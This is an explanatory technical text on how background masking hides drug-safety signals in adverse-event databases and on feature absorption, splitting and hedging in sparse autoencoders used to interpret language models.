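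The penalty also shrinks the coefficients of the drugs it keeps, because the fitted count for each one falls short of the observed count by λ. If λ is 20, a drug with 30 reports against 5 expected gets a fitted count of 10, which reduces its ratio from 6 to 2. For a drug with 3,000 reports, the same shortfall barely changes the ratio. Some software rescales the indicators first, which makes the cutoff grow with the square root of the drug's total number of reports. This penalizes rare drugs much less and resembles an ordinary significance test, in which small counts also need a larger ratio.

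### How well regression performs

Caster, Norén and colleagues (2010), in *Large‐scale regression‐based pattern discovery*, were the first to run such a regression on a large scale, using VigiBase. The regression removed some false positives and recovered some associations that other drugs had hidden. It identified some established safety problems earlier than the standard measure did, but did not identify others as early. Estimating the coefficients is also less transparent than calculating a measure from a two-by-two table. For both reasons, Caster and colleagues recommended running regression alongside the existing measures.

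Later work has tried to improve how the lasso selects drugs. The first stage of the adaptive lasso estimates a rough coefficient for each drug, and the second gives each drug its own penalty, usually inversely proportional to that coefficient. Drugs that looked important in the first stage therefore get a small penalty, and in some versions a drug with a first-stage coefficient of zero cannot be selected in the second.

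Masking could return if the first stage considers drugs one at a time. A masked drug would then have a small first-stage coefficient and receive a heavy penalty in the second stage, which would otherwise have removed the masking. Taking the first-stage coefficients from a regression on all drugs avoids this problem but keeps the lasso's difficulty with rare drugs.

*New adaptive lasso approaches for variable selection in automated pharmacovigilance signal detection* (Courtois, Tubert-Bitter and Ahmed, 2021) compares 14 methods on 452,914 French reports. The reference set had 133 drugs known to cause liver injury and 203 known to raise no such concern. The table shows five of the methods. The propensity score in the last row is the probability that a report names a drug, given the other drugs on the report. Analysts use it to weight the reports so that those with and without the drug are otherwise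 similar.

| Method | Drugs flagged | Harmful drugs caught (of 133) | False alarms (of 203) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drug at a time | 249 | 69 | 13 |
| Lasso, λ chosen for best prediction | 220 | 74 | 5 |
| Lasso, λ chosen by a stricter criterion (BIC) | 170 | 60 | 5 |
| Adaptive lasso, weights from repeated subsampling | 153 | 58 | 2 |
| Propensity-score weighting | 86 | 40 | 0 |

All four alternatives raised fewer false alarms than the one-drug-at-a-time test, but only the lasso tuned for prediction caught more harmful drugs. In simulations where no drug was harmful, that lasso still flagged at least one drug in up to about 31% of runs, compared with about 1% or less for the one-drug test. On this evidence, regression mainly reduces false alarms, but the purpose of unmasking is to find signals that the ordinary analysis misses.

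Liver injury may not be a good test of unmasking, however. More than 1,100 drugs had at least four reports of it, so probably no single drug dominated the background. Regression's advantage here may have come mostly from separating the effects of drugs that patients take together.

The simulations also confirmed that rare drugs are hard to find. All the methods were less sensitive to harmful drugs with 20 to 100 reports than to those with more. This is only partly because of the penalty. In the simulations with about 250 reports of the event, almost all of these rare drugs had three or fewer reports of it, which is too few for any method.

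Some evaluations exclude drugs with few reports from the start. In *Propensity Score-Based Approaches in High Dimension for Pharmacovigilance Signal Detection*, Courtois, Pariente and colleagues (2018) compared methods only on drugs with more than ten reports in total and more than three of liver injury. This left 922 of the 2,344 drugs. Regression again beat the one-drug-at-a-time method, but we can't tell from this result whether it would do so for the other 1,422.

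The regression-adjusted gamma Poisson shrinker (RGPS) uses regression only to correct the expected count. It first finds the products that seem to be reported disproportionately often with an event. It then fits a logistic regression with those products as predictors and uses the result to adjust the background rate for every other product. Finally, it shrinks the corrected ratio, as the EBGM does. If the product of interest and a strong predictor often appear on the same reports, RGPS lowers the estimates for both, because it is unclear which one is responsible.

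### Stratification and subgroups

A stratified analysis splits the reports into groups, such as age bands, and calculates an expected count for each. It then compares the sum of these counts with the observed total. A subgroup analysis keeps the groups separate and gives one result for each. Both methods handle confounding well. For example, Fusaroli and colleagues compared men taking finasteride with other men only.

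Whether splitting also removes masking depends on which subgroups contain the masker's reports. If a childhood vaccine masks a drug that only adults take, splitting by age removes the masking. If the same patients take both products, splitting can make the masking worse, as Fusaroli and colleagues warn, because the masker may account for a larger share of the event's reports in that group than in the whole database.

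In the osteonecrosis study, Qi and colleagues restricted the analysis to reports from people with HIV. Of the osteonecrosis cases in those reports, 94% named tenofovir disoproxil, the HIV drug at the centre of the litigation, or a drug sold in combination with it. The table shows how this affected the RORs of three older HIV drugs.

| Drug | Whole database | HIV reports only | HIV reports without the litigated drugs |
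|---|---|---|---|
| Atazanavir | 6.94 | 0.18 | 1.62 |
| Stavudine | 19.92 | 0.43 | 3.83 |
| Indinavir | 60.95 | 1.34 | 12.2 |

When Qi and colleagues removed the litigated drugs from the HIV subgroup, each ROR rose about ninefold, and all three had a lower bound above 1. Without that step, someone looking only at the subgroup would conclude that the disease explained all three associations. In the whole database, removing both the litigated drugs and the osteoporosis drugs had raised RORs by a factor of only 2.35. Masking was therefore about four times as strong in the subgroup, although the analysts had chosen it to make the comparison fairer.

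Subgrouping worked better for diseases without a dominant masker. Mycophenolate, which prevents the rejection of transplanted organs, had a reporting odds ratio (ROR) of 2.58 in the whole database but 0.89 among transplant patients. That suggests the patients' condition or their other treatment explains the association. The ROR for the leukaemia drug asparaginase fell from 13.33 in the whole database to 7.14 among leukaemia patients, so the disease explains only part of its signal.

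*A stratification method based on clustering for the minimization of data masking* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2020) grouped reports by frequency instead of by patient characteristics. The data were Chinese reports from 2010 and 2011, covering 1,763 drugs and 37,193 drug-event pairs. A clustering algorithm first sorted the drugs into three groups by number of reports, which separated the antibiotic levofloxacin, with 111,335 reports, from drugs with only three reports. The algorithm then split each group by event frequency, and split the resulting groups again by the frequency of each drug-event pair. Wei and colleagues calculated the IC separately in each of the 21 final clusters.

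Clustering increased the number of SDRs from 6,853 to 10,336. Recall, measured against reactions listed on product labels, rose from 29.9% to 40.4%, while precision fell from 54.6% to 48.8%. Of the 3,483 additional SDRs, 38% (1,307) were listed reactions, compared with 29% of all the pairs that the ordinary analysis had not flagged, so the additional SDRs were only moderately better than a random selection from those pairs. However, except at the strictest thresholds, clustering had higher recall than the ordinary analysis at the same precision, so it achieved more than lowering the threshold would have.

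It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from unmasking, because Wei and colleagues counted a listed reaction as masked whenever the ordinary analysis missed it. The last clustering step is also questionable because it groups pairs by their observed counts, which are part of what the analysis is supposed to test. For levofloxacin and skin discolouration, a pair with 41 reports, the lower bound of the IC rose from −3.46 to 3.70, a more than hundredfold increase in the ratio. Another drug would need to account for more than 99% of the event's reports to mask a pair that strongly. More likely, the clustering removed levofloxacin's common reactions from its total, which made every rare reaction look like a larger share of its reports.

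Still, some of the new SDRs were useful. They included reactions to levofloxacin and two other drugs that the Chinese regulator warned about between 2012 and 2014 but the ordinary analysis had not flagged. Because the method has lower precision, Wei and colleagues suggest using it alongside the ordinary analysis.

### Choosing a different comparison group

Most analyses compare a drug with everything else in the database. An active-comparator design compares it only with other drugs for the same condition, so that the patients being compared are more alike. This can also remove masking if the masking drug treats a different condition. For example, comparing venlafaxine only with other antidepressants would have left most of the statin reports out of the background.

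If the masker is one of the comparison drugs, however, the design concentrates its effect. *Masking in Active Comparator Designs in Pharmacovigilance* (Bai, Douros and Gravel, 2024) studied two diabetes drugs of the same class, rosiglitazone and pioglitazone. In 2007, concerns about rosiglitazone and the heart led to a surge of reports about it. Bai and colleagues calculated pioglitazone's PRR in FDA data with and without the rosiglitazone reports, for both kinds of comparison. The table gives the relative change after removal, where 0 means no change and 1 means the PRR doubled.

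| Event and period | Compared with all other drugs | Active comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, 1999 to early 2007 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Heart attack, 2007 to 2013 | 0.41 | 18.00 |
| Heart failure, 1999 to early 2007 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| Heart failure, 2007 to 2013 | 0.04 | 1.03 |

A relative change of 18 means that pioglitazone's PRR for heart attack became 19 times as large. According to the masking formula, rosiglitazone must then have accounted for at least 95% of the heart attack reports in the comparison group. In the comparison with all other drugs, the same reports could have made up as little as 29%. Masking can occur without a surge of publicity, since the heart failure results already showed noticeable masking in the active-comparator design before 2007.

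Bai and colleagues chose this pair because they expected masking, so the size of the effect is not typical. The corrected PRR is also imprecise because it relies on at most 5% of the comparison group's heart attack reports. But the example shows that an analyst should check the largest contributors to a small comparison group before trusting a ratio near or below 1.

An active comparator also cannot reveal a harm that all the compared drugs share. If every drug in a class causes a reaction at the same rate, each has a ratio of 1 compared with the others. Velaglucerase alfa, a treatment for the inherited disorder Gaucher disease, had an ROR for osteonecrosis of 16.07 in the whole database but 0.85 among patients with the disease, many of whom took a similar drug, imiglucerase. Qi and colleagues attribute the association to the disease, which is known to damage bone. They are probably right,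 but a harm shared by both drugs would produce the same drop.

### Negative controls

All of these corrections change the estimate for a particular drug, whereas negative controls measure how distorted the background is. The analyst picks drugs with no plausible link to the event and calculates their RORs. These should scatter around 1 if the background is sound, so if they all fall well below 1, something is inflating the expected counts.

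Qi and colleagues found severe masking in the osteonecrosis data this way. Removing the dominant groups raised the median ROR of their 34 control drugs from 0.16 to only 0.44, which closed about half of the gap to 1 on a logarithmic scale. The masking ratio could not have shown this, because it measures the effect of a masker the analyst has already named. The RORs of control drugs reflect the combined effect of all maskers, including unsuspected ones.

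Qi and colleagues also fitted a normal distribution to the logarithms of the control drugs' RORs. Its mean was −1.70, which corresponds to an ROR about 5.5 times too low, and its standard deviation was 0.62. This distribution can replace the usual assumption that an unrelated drug has an ROR of 1. Under it, about 95% of unrelated drugs would have RORs between 0.05 and 0.62, so a drug with an ROR of 1 would stand out, at 2.7 standard deviations above the mean.

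However, that drug might stand out because of confounding. A cancer drug with an ROR of 1 could exceed the controls because its users are much sicker than people who take antihistamines or statins. To separate the two explanations, the controls would have to be drugs taken by similar patients, and for many serious diseases there may be few drugs that are both common enough and clearly harmless.

Qi and colleagues retested their 47 original signals against the new distribution. All of them remained significant, but they treated this only as a consistency check because a distribution centred below 1 is easier to exceed. They also declined to multiply each drug's ROR by 5.5. The controls vary so much that a single correction factor would be far too large for some drugs and too small for others. Negative controls are therefore more useful for deciding whether an event needs unmasking than for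 correcting individual RORs.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

The relative reporting ratio includes a product's own reports in the background. If a product has a share s of all reports, its expected count for an event is s times the event's total. Its observed count cannot exceed that total, so its ratio cannot exceed 1/s, which is 2 for a product with half of all reports.

By October 2021, COVID-19 vaccines appeared in 49% of the 1.6 million reports in VAERS, the US vaccine database. Researchers compared EBGM with RGPS for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, using seven events chosen for strong masking. Both scores measure disproportionate reporting, which doesn't prove harm. RGPS scores were higher on average, by between 40% (Bell's palsy) and 230% (shingles). Chickenpox and shingles vaccines masked the shingles signal, while the two COVID-19 vaccines masked each other's signal for myocarditis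 (heart muscle inflammation). Across the database, 2.3% of vaccine-event pairs for COVID-19 vaccines were potentially masked, compared with 0.3% for other vaccines.

The FDA also adjusted for the year of each report. In an April 2021 email released by Senator Ron Johnson's office, statistician Bill DuMouchel warned that COVID-19 vaccines made up over 99% of that year's reports, which kept ratios near 1.

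*Consequences of underestimated statistical safety signals, potential risks and suspected adverse reactions* (Wiseman, 2026) is testimony from an April 2026 hearing of Johnson's Senate subcommittee. The hearing's title included the accusation that officials had "purposely turned a blind eye". In September, David Willman alleged in the *BMJ* that officials knew the method was flawed and suppressed efforts to fix it.

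In a released 2023 email, the FDA's Narayan Nair wrote that staff knew of the limitation but thought it would be problematic to use a new, possibly unvalidated tool during an emergency authorisation. A 2021 FDA draft listed other safeguards, including daily review of serious reports and population-based monitoring, which had temporarily flagged heart attacks.

Gorski (2026) criticised the investigation in *Once again, The BMJ, wittingly or unwittingly, reinforces an antivax narrative*. *Possible flaws found in early US COVID vaccine safety monitoring* (Tribe, 2026) quotes vaccinologist Helen Petousis-Harris, who called the investigation's questions legitimate but said one method's failure did not mean the whole system had collapsed. Other VAERS analyses and other surveillance systems identified myocarditis in 2021, and investigators later established that it was a rare adverse effect of mRNA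 vaccines.

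## Feature absorption: why a general latent misses specific cases

Feature absorption, a term introduced by Chanin and colleagues, is the autoencoder failure that resembles masking. It involves a parent feature and a child feature that occurs only when the parent does. For example, "starts with S" is a parent of "short" because "short" always starts with S. The child's latent comes to include the parent's direction, so the parent's latent doesn't fire, or fires only weakly, when the child is present.

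### The word "short"

The main example is latent 6510 in the layer 3 SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. It seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, and anyone who looked through the words it fires on would probably label it "starts with S". But it doesn't fire on the token "short", although the model can spell the word and a probe on the same activations correctly classifies it.

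Latent 1085 fires instead of latent 6510. It responds to variants of "short", such as "SHORT", and its decoder direction has a small component along the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine similarity with the probe (0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical ones) is 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction as latent 6510 normally would.

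To test whether the model uses this component, Chanin and colleagues ran an ablation, which sets a latent to zero and measures how the model's output changes. They gave the model a few words with their first letters and then asked for the first letter of "short". They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Ablating latent 1085 changed this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5.

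Latent 1085 probably also carries other information about the word "short", which could have caused the change. Chanin and colleagues therefore removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and ablated what was left. This had no effect, so the model was relying on the S component. For this word, the first-letter information passes through a latent that anyone would label "short", and the latent labelled "starts with S" contributes nothing.

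### Why training favours absorption

Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption can lower an SAE's loss. Let v₁ be the parent's direction and v₂ the child's. The parameter δ sets how much of the parent's direction the child's latent takes over, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it):

| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | v₁ − δv₂ | v₁ |
| Child's latent | v₂ | v₂ + δv₁ |

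The parent's encoder row now subtracts some of the child's direction, which weakens the latent when the child is present. The child's decoder column makes up for this by adding the same amount of the parent's direction. If the two directions are perpendicular and each feature has strength 1 when present, the latents take these values:

| Features present | Parent's latent | Child's latent | Reconstruction |
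|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 1 | 0 | v₁ |
| Parent and child | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)v₁ + (v₂ + δv₁) = v₁ + v₂ |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so the reconstruction error can't reveal absorption. Only the sparsity penalty changes. Before multiplication by λ, the average cost of the two latents is

P(parent and child) × (2 − δ) + P(parent only)

Suppose the parent feature is present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, so the parent occurs without the child in 20%. Without absorption, the sparsity penalty is 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30. With full absorption, it is 0.05 × 1 + 0.20 = 0.25. The parent's latent then fires on only 20 of every 25 inputs that contain the parent, so its recall falls from 100% to 80%. The inputs it misses are exactly those that contain the child.

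A parent's latent can miss most relevant inputs when the parent has many children. If ten children each appeared in 2% of inputs, never two at once, full absorption would cut the sparsity penalty from 0.45 to 0.25. The parent's latent would then fire on only 5 of every 25 relevant inputs, a recall of 20%.

The proof assumes that features are perpendicular and have fixed strength, that the child feature never occurs without its parent, and that other latents represent all other features perfectly. It also compares only SAEs with weights of the form shown above. It therefore shows that absorption beats the intuitive solution under these conditions, but it doesn't show that training will always find absorption.

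The proof also lets the child's decoder column grow longer as δ increases. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design, in which every column has a fixed length. If that length is 1, the child's latent has to fire at √(1 + δ²) instead of 1, and the penalty with full absorption is 0.05 × 1.41 + 0.20 = 0.27. Absorption still lowers the penalty, but by 0.03 instead of 0.05.

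Chanin and colleagues also saw absorption emerge in training. They kept the frequencies used above but changed their artificial data so that one of the four features (the child) occurred only with another (the parent). In the SAE trained on these data, the parent's latent stopped firing on inputs with the child, and the child's decoder column became a mixture of both directions. The two unrelated features were unaffected.

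### Partial absorption

Real features vary in strength, and this can leave the parent's latent weakly active. Chanin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a parent of varying strength and gave these sample values:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

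These values match the proof's weights with δ = 0.78 and decoder columns of length 1. The child's latent adds about 0.78 of the parent's direction whenever it fires, and the parent's latent supplies the rest. At a strength of 0.75, nothing is left to supply, so the parent's latent does not fire. A detector with a cutoff of zero would catch the other two cases, but one with a cutoff of 0.5 would miss both.

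Partial absorption also occurs when the child sometimes appears without the parent. In another experiment, the parent was absent from 5% of the child's occurrences. When both features were present, the parent's latent fired at 0.67, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.33. Full absorption would have caused larger reconstruction errors when the child appeared alone, because the child's latent would have added the parent's full direction. With partial absorption, it still adds about 0.3 of that direction.

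Absorption also occurs in Top-K SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring latents on each token instead of using an L1 penalty. Representing a parent and child with one latent instead of two leaves room for another latent, which can improve the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption in a small BatchTopK SAE, a related type that applies the limit across a batch of inputs instead of to each input.

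In real Top-K SAEs, the general latent usually misses a case because other latents have higher scores, not because its own score is zero. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined tokens on which a specific latent fired but the general one did not. With k = 20, the general latent had a positive score on 85% to 96% of these tokens, compared with 2% to 12% for a random latent. At k = 80 and above, it was rarely close to firing, with a median rank between 500 and 2,900.

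Zhang and colleagues also found that the encoder rows of general and specific latents were nearly perpendicular. This is compatible with the proof, in which full absorption gives the two rows a cosine of −0.71, because that figure applies to a parent with a single child. If a parent's encoder row subtracted 100 perpendicular children equally, its cosine with each would be about −0.1.

### Telling absorption from splitting

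A general latent can also miss cases because of feature splitting, in which the SAE divides a concept into recognisable parts. In one Gemma SAE, for example, latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L". Each misses many L words, but together they cover the letter well, so the split does little harm if someone finds both.

Chanin and colleagues use k-sparse probing to find such groups. They train an L1-penalized probe on all the latents and keep the k latents with the largest weights. They then train an ordinary probe on only those k latents and measure how its F1 score changes as k increases.

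Chanin and colleagues count an additional latent as part of a split, and so as one of the concept's main latents, if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, adding a second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. A latent for a single word, such as "short", covers too few tokens to meet this threshold, so the main latents still miss the tokens it absorbs.

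The cutoff on F1 gain can blur the distinction between feature splitting and absorption for small groups of concepts. Suppose an SAE has a latent for each weekday or animal but no general latent for either group, and the latents already selected catch 90% of cases without false alarms. Adding a latent for a member that makes up another 5% would raise F1 by 0.027, from 0.947 to 0.974. This gain is just below the cutoff, so a metric could count that member as absorbed even though the SAE had only split the concept.

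### Two ways to measure absorption

The original metric relies on ablation. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues find the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the main latents. They estimate the effect of ablating each latent on up to 200 of these tokens. A token counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

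By this measure, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and some they trained on small Qwen and Llama models.

"A is for Absorption" says its metric probably underestimates absorption. The metric ignores a token if a main latent fires even slightly, which excludes partial absorption. It also requires one dominant latent, so it misses cases where two or three specific latents share the parent's direction. Finally, it doesn't work after about layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has moved the first-letter information from the word's position to the position where it writes its answer, so ablating latents at the word no longer has much effect.

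Karvonen and colleagues designed the SAEBench metric to avoid these limits. It measures how much each latent adds along the probe's direction, which is the latent's value multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction and the probe's direction. Let M be the total contribution of the main latents and A the total from the other latents that contribute positively. If M is less than the activation's own component along the probe's direction, the token's score is

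absorption score = A/(A + M)

Otherwise the score is 0. The SAE's overall score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose the main latents contribute 6 to the activation's component along the probe's direction and the other latents contribute 3. The absorption score is 3/(6 + 3), or 0.33, but the ablation metric counts no absorption because a main latent fired. For a token like "short", where the main latent does not fire and another latent contributes along that direction instead, the score is 1.

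The SAEBench score therefore doesn't measure the rate of missed cases, because an average of 0.3 could mean that the main latents don't fire on 30% of tokens, or that they fire on every token and supply 70% of the direction. The default settings also count any positive contribution from any other latent, so some of the score may come from chance overlap between directions.

Later studies have changed these settings. Zhang and colleagues count a token as absorbed only if the main latents are inactive and another latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe's direction. As a result, absorption figures from different papers often can't be compared, even when the papers use the same spelling task.

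Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler measure, the share of a letter's tokens on which a specific latent fires and no main latent does. It doesn't need the probe's direction, and across their Top-K SAEs its correlation with the probe-based rate was 0.975. It still requires labelled tokens, but it is closer to what someone relying on the general latent needs to know.

### Width and sparsity

Absorption increased with the number of latents and with sparsity in the Gemma SAEs that Chanin and colleagues studied. Both trends fit the mechanism. A wider SAE has room for latents that track rarer and more specific concepts, and each of these can absorb a parent feature. A sparser SAE can have fewer latents active at once, so it benefits more from representing two features with one latent.

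Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents across seven designs. Absorption worsened with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. It was lower in SAEs with a higher L0.

Zhang and colleagues' results show both trends, as well as what gets worse when absorption is reduced. All the SAEs in the table are Top-K SAEs on the first-letter task.

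| Latents | L0 | Tokens on which only a specific latent fires | Precision of the general latent | F1 of the general latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 40 | 2% | 58% | 0.68 |
| 65,000 | 40 | 35% | 80% | 0.39 |
| 65,000 | 160 | 4% | 42% | 0.55 |
| 65,000 | 640 | 0% | 16% | 0.19 |

At an L0 of 40, increasing the number of latents from 4,000 to 65,000 raised the share of absorbed tokens from 2% to 35%. Raising the L0 of the 65,000-latent SAE to 640 eliminated absorption, but the general latent then fired on at least half the tokens of about nine letters, so it rarely missed a case but was usually wrong when it fired. These results agree with Chanin and colleagues' conclusion that changing an SAE's size or sparsity is not enough to solve the problem.

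An SAE can have poor recall even when its absorption rate is low. Zhang and colleagues' ReLU SAEs, which use an L1 penalty, never had an absorption rate above 7.8%. But in those with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9% to 70% of a letter's tokens. These SAEs had no latent that represented the letter well, and none had taken over the letter's direction from the main latents.

Some misses come from the language model itself. Zhang and colleagues found that latents that fire on most words starting with a given letter tended to miss non-English words, such as Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-". The model encodes the first letter of these words only weakly, and the probe often failed on them too. Absorption explains only the misses where the model clearly represents the concept and another latent carries it.

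The link with sparsity may not hold for every model. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) trained SAEs with about 25,000 latents on GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model than Gemma-2-2B. When they raised L0 from 60 to 240, the average absorption score on the spelling task rose from 11.6% to 23.1% in Top-K SAEs and from 9.1% to 32.4% in BatchTopK SAEs. The share of tokens with silent main latents also rose in BatchTopK SAEs but fell from 22.0% to 17.8% in Top-K SAEs.

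The choice of model may explain part of the disagreement. Karvonen and colleagues also saw different patterns in a small model, Pythia-160M, and suggested that small models represent concepts such as spelling less robustly. The metric probably matters too, since Dalili and Mahdavi's average score includes partial absorption, unlike Chanin and colleagues' rate. There is therefore good evidence that sparser SAEs absorb more in Gemma-2-2B, but only weak evidence that this holds generally.

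### Do the metrics agree on other properties?

Almost all of these measurements concern the first letters of words, so it is unclear whether the metrics work for other features. In the blog post *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák tested both kinds of metric on whether a word is capitalised. The projection-based metric found absorption in 12% of 130 cases, compared with 3% for random directions. The ablation-based metric found none in 727 candidate tokens on Gemma-2-2B or in 273 on Gemma-2-9B.

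Dvořák ruled out some simple explanations. The larger model identified capitalised words with 91% accuracy, so it could do the task. At the same layer, the ablation metric found a 4.5% absorption rate for spelling, so it could detect absorption there. The metric still found some absorption when Dvořák made the spelling task harder and accuracy fell to about 90%.

The projection result is much less certain than the ablation result. The 95% intervals for the 12% and 3% figures overlap slightly, and capitalisation was the only non-spelling property with enough cases for a useful test. Dvořák's version of the metric also required a single dominant latent, which SAEBench's default settings do not. No other study appears to have repeated the comparison.

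Even if the result holds up, it doesn't show that the general latent activated on every capitalised word. The ablation metric is zero when several latents share the parent's direction, and Dvořák suggests that the SAE may spread capitalisation over several latents in this way. The two metrics would then disagree because the ablation metric measures whether the model's answer depends on a single latent, while the other measures which latents carry the direction.

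*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) independently audited several SAEBench metrics but left out the absorption metric because it diagnoses a specific failure instead of scoring an SAE's quality. The audit therefore doesn't establish whether the absorption metric is reliable.

### Evidence beyond spelling

Dalili and Mahdavi provide the best available measurements for concepts defined by meaning. They tested ten families of words, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals, in ordinary text. Each family, such as "weekday", was a general concept, and its members, such as "Monday", were the specific cases. The table gives results for GPT-2 SAEs with an L0 of 120. A case is fully absorbed if all the main latents are inactive and another latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe's direction.

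| SAE | Letters: average score | Letters: fully absorbed | Families: average score | Families: fully absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 21.7% | 22.8% | 52.7% | 25.0% |
| BatchTopK | 25.3% | 21.4% | 55.2% | 29.6% |

The average scores were more than twice as high for word families as for letters, but the shares of fully absorbed cases were similar. Much of the additional absorption may therefore be partial, with the main latents firing but supplying only some of the family's direction. The Top-K results for families varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points for the average score and 14 for full absorption.

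These figures suggest that absorption isn't limited to spelling, but they are based only on projections. Dalili and Mahdavi didn't use ablation to test whether the model relied on the absorbing latents. Some cases may also be splitting rather than absorption, because a latent for a less common member can fall below the F1 cutoff.

Another study of word families uses "absorption" in nearly the opposite sense. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study when several children, such as "apple" and "banana", collapse into a shared direction for their parent, "fruit". Suppose k children are present, each differing from the parent by a component of length α, and every active latent costs λ. Separate latents for the children cost λk and leave no error, while a single parent latent costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The parent latent alone is cheaper when

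λ > α²k/(k − 1)

In that case the general latent fires as it should, and the SAE loses the distinctions between the specific concepts. The *HiPACE* experiments on Pythia-160M compared decoder directions instead of counting missed cases, so they don't give a rate for the kind of absorption that affects recall.

No published work appears to measure absorption for deception or any other safety-relevant concept. Spelling may also be unusually prone to absorption, because a token can be "short" or "snake" but not both. In the proof, if two fully absorbed children occur together, each of their latents adds the parent's direction, so the reconstruction contains it twice. This error would discourage full absorption of children that often occur together. For example, one message can be both flattering and misleading, so different forms of deception might absorb a general deception latent less completely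 than individual words absorb a first letter. Dalili and Mahdavi's families don't test this, because a word rarely names two weekdays or two animals at once.

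## Other ways a decomposition loses a rare feature, and designs meant to prevent it

Absorption affects features that have their own latents. An SAE can also lose a feature because the feature is too rare to get a latent, because one latent combines it with a related feature, or because stronger latents fill a fixed number of slots. The feature's content ends up in a different place in each case, so a design that prevents one kind of loss can make another worse.

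### Too rare to earn a latent

Suppose a feature has strength m on a share p of tokens and is perpendicular to everything else. Without a latent, it adds m² to the squared error each time it occurs. With a latent of its own, the loss is lowest when the latent fires at m − λ/2, slightly below the true strength because of the L1 penalty. If m is larger than λ/2, the latent's average saving is

saving = p(m − λ/2)²

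Representing a feature that appears on one token in 100 therefore lowers the loss 10,000 times as much as representing an equally strong feature that appears on one token in a million. The rare feature would have to be about 100 times as strong to lower the loss by the same amount. An SAE with a limited number of latents lowers its loss most by using them for frequent features.

The shortage of latents is the cause here, not the sparsity penalty. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, showed that an extra latent can lower the loss of an idealised L1 SAE whenever the error on even a single input exceeds a threshold set by λ. This condition doesn't depend on frequency, so an ideal SAE with unlimited latents would represent a strong feature that occurs only once.

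Real SAEs probably have far fewer latents than they need. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, whose frequencies ranged from 40% down to 0.05%. At least three-quarters of the features could not have a latent of their own. They chose this shortage because they think language models always have more features than their SAEs have latents. Their F1 score is an average over latents, each compared with its best-matching feature, so a feature without a latent doesn't lower it.

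The missing feature's content stays in the reconstruction error, x − x̂. To look for it, one can train one probe on the error and another on the reconstruction. If the probe on the error succeeds and the one on the reconstruction fails, the SAE has left the concept out. Success on the error alone proves little, since the shortfall of λ/2 leaves a trace of every active feature in the error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which compared SAEs on clinical text, gives broader evidence that such content exists. General-purpose SAEs from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection left linear structure in their errors that extra latents could in principle have represented.

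Searching for the latent that best matches a concept is a weaker test when the concept is rare. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), for example, none of the four images retrieved for the concept "purple underparts" showed purple underparts. Matching scores also rose with the number of latents in untrained SAEs, so a good match in a large SAE may be due to chance.

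### Hedging

A feature without its own latent can end up partly in another feature's latent. Dorrell proved that an optimal dictionary can leave a feature entirely in the error if the feature varies widely while the existing latents are off. A child feature doesn't meet this condition because it occurs only when its parent does. If "labrador" never occurs without "dog", and only "dog" has a latent, the optimal "dog" latent includes some of the "labrador" direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular.

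*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this kind of mixing "hedging". The reconstruction error causes hedging, whereas the sparsity penalty causes absorption.

Suppose the parent and child occur as often as in the absorption example, with the parent in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, always with the parent, but the SAE has only one latent. If that latent represents the parent alone, it misses the child completely, and the average squared error is 0.05. If its direction includes 0.24 units of the child for every unit of the parent, the error falls to 0.038, the lowest possible for a latent whose encoder and decoder directions are the same. Reconstruction gets slightly worse for inputs with only the parent, but improves by more for inputs with both features. When Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on such data, the child's component was about a quarter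 of the parent's in both the encoder and the decoder.

This latent fires at 0.97 on the parent alone and at 1.20 when the child is also present. Unlike an absorbed latent, it fires on every case of the parent, but it can't reliably identify the child, because a stronger parent would also raise the activation. About 0.72 of the child's direction remains in the error.

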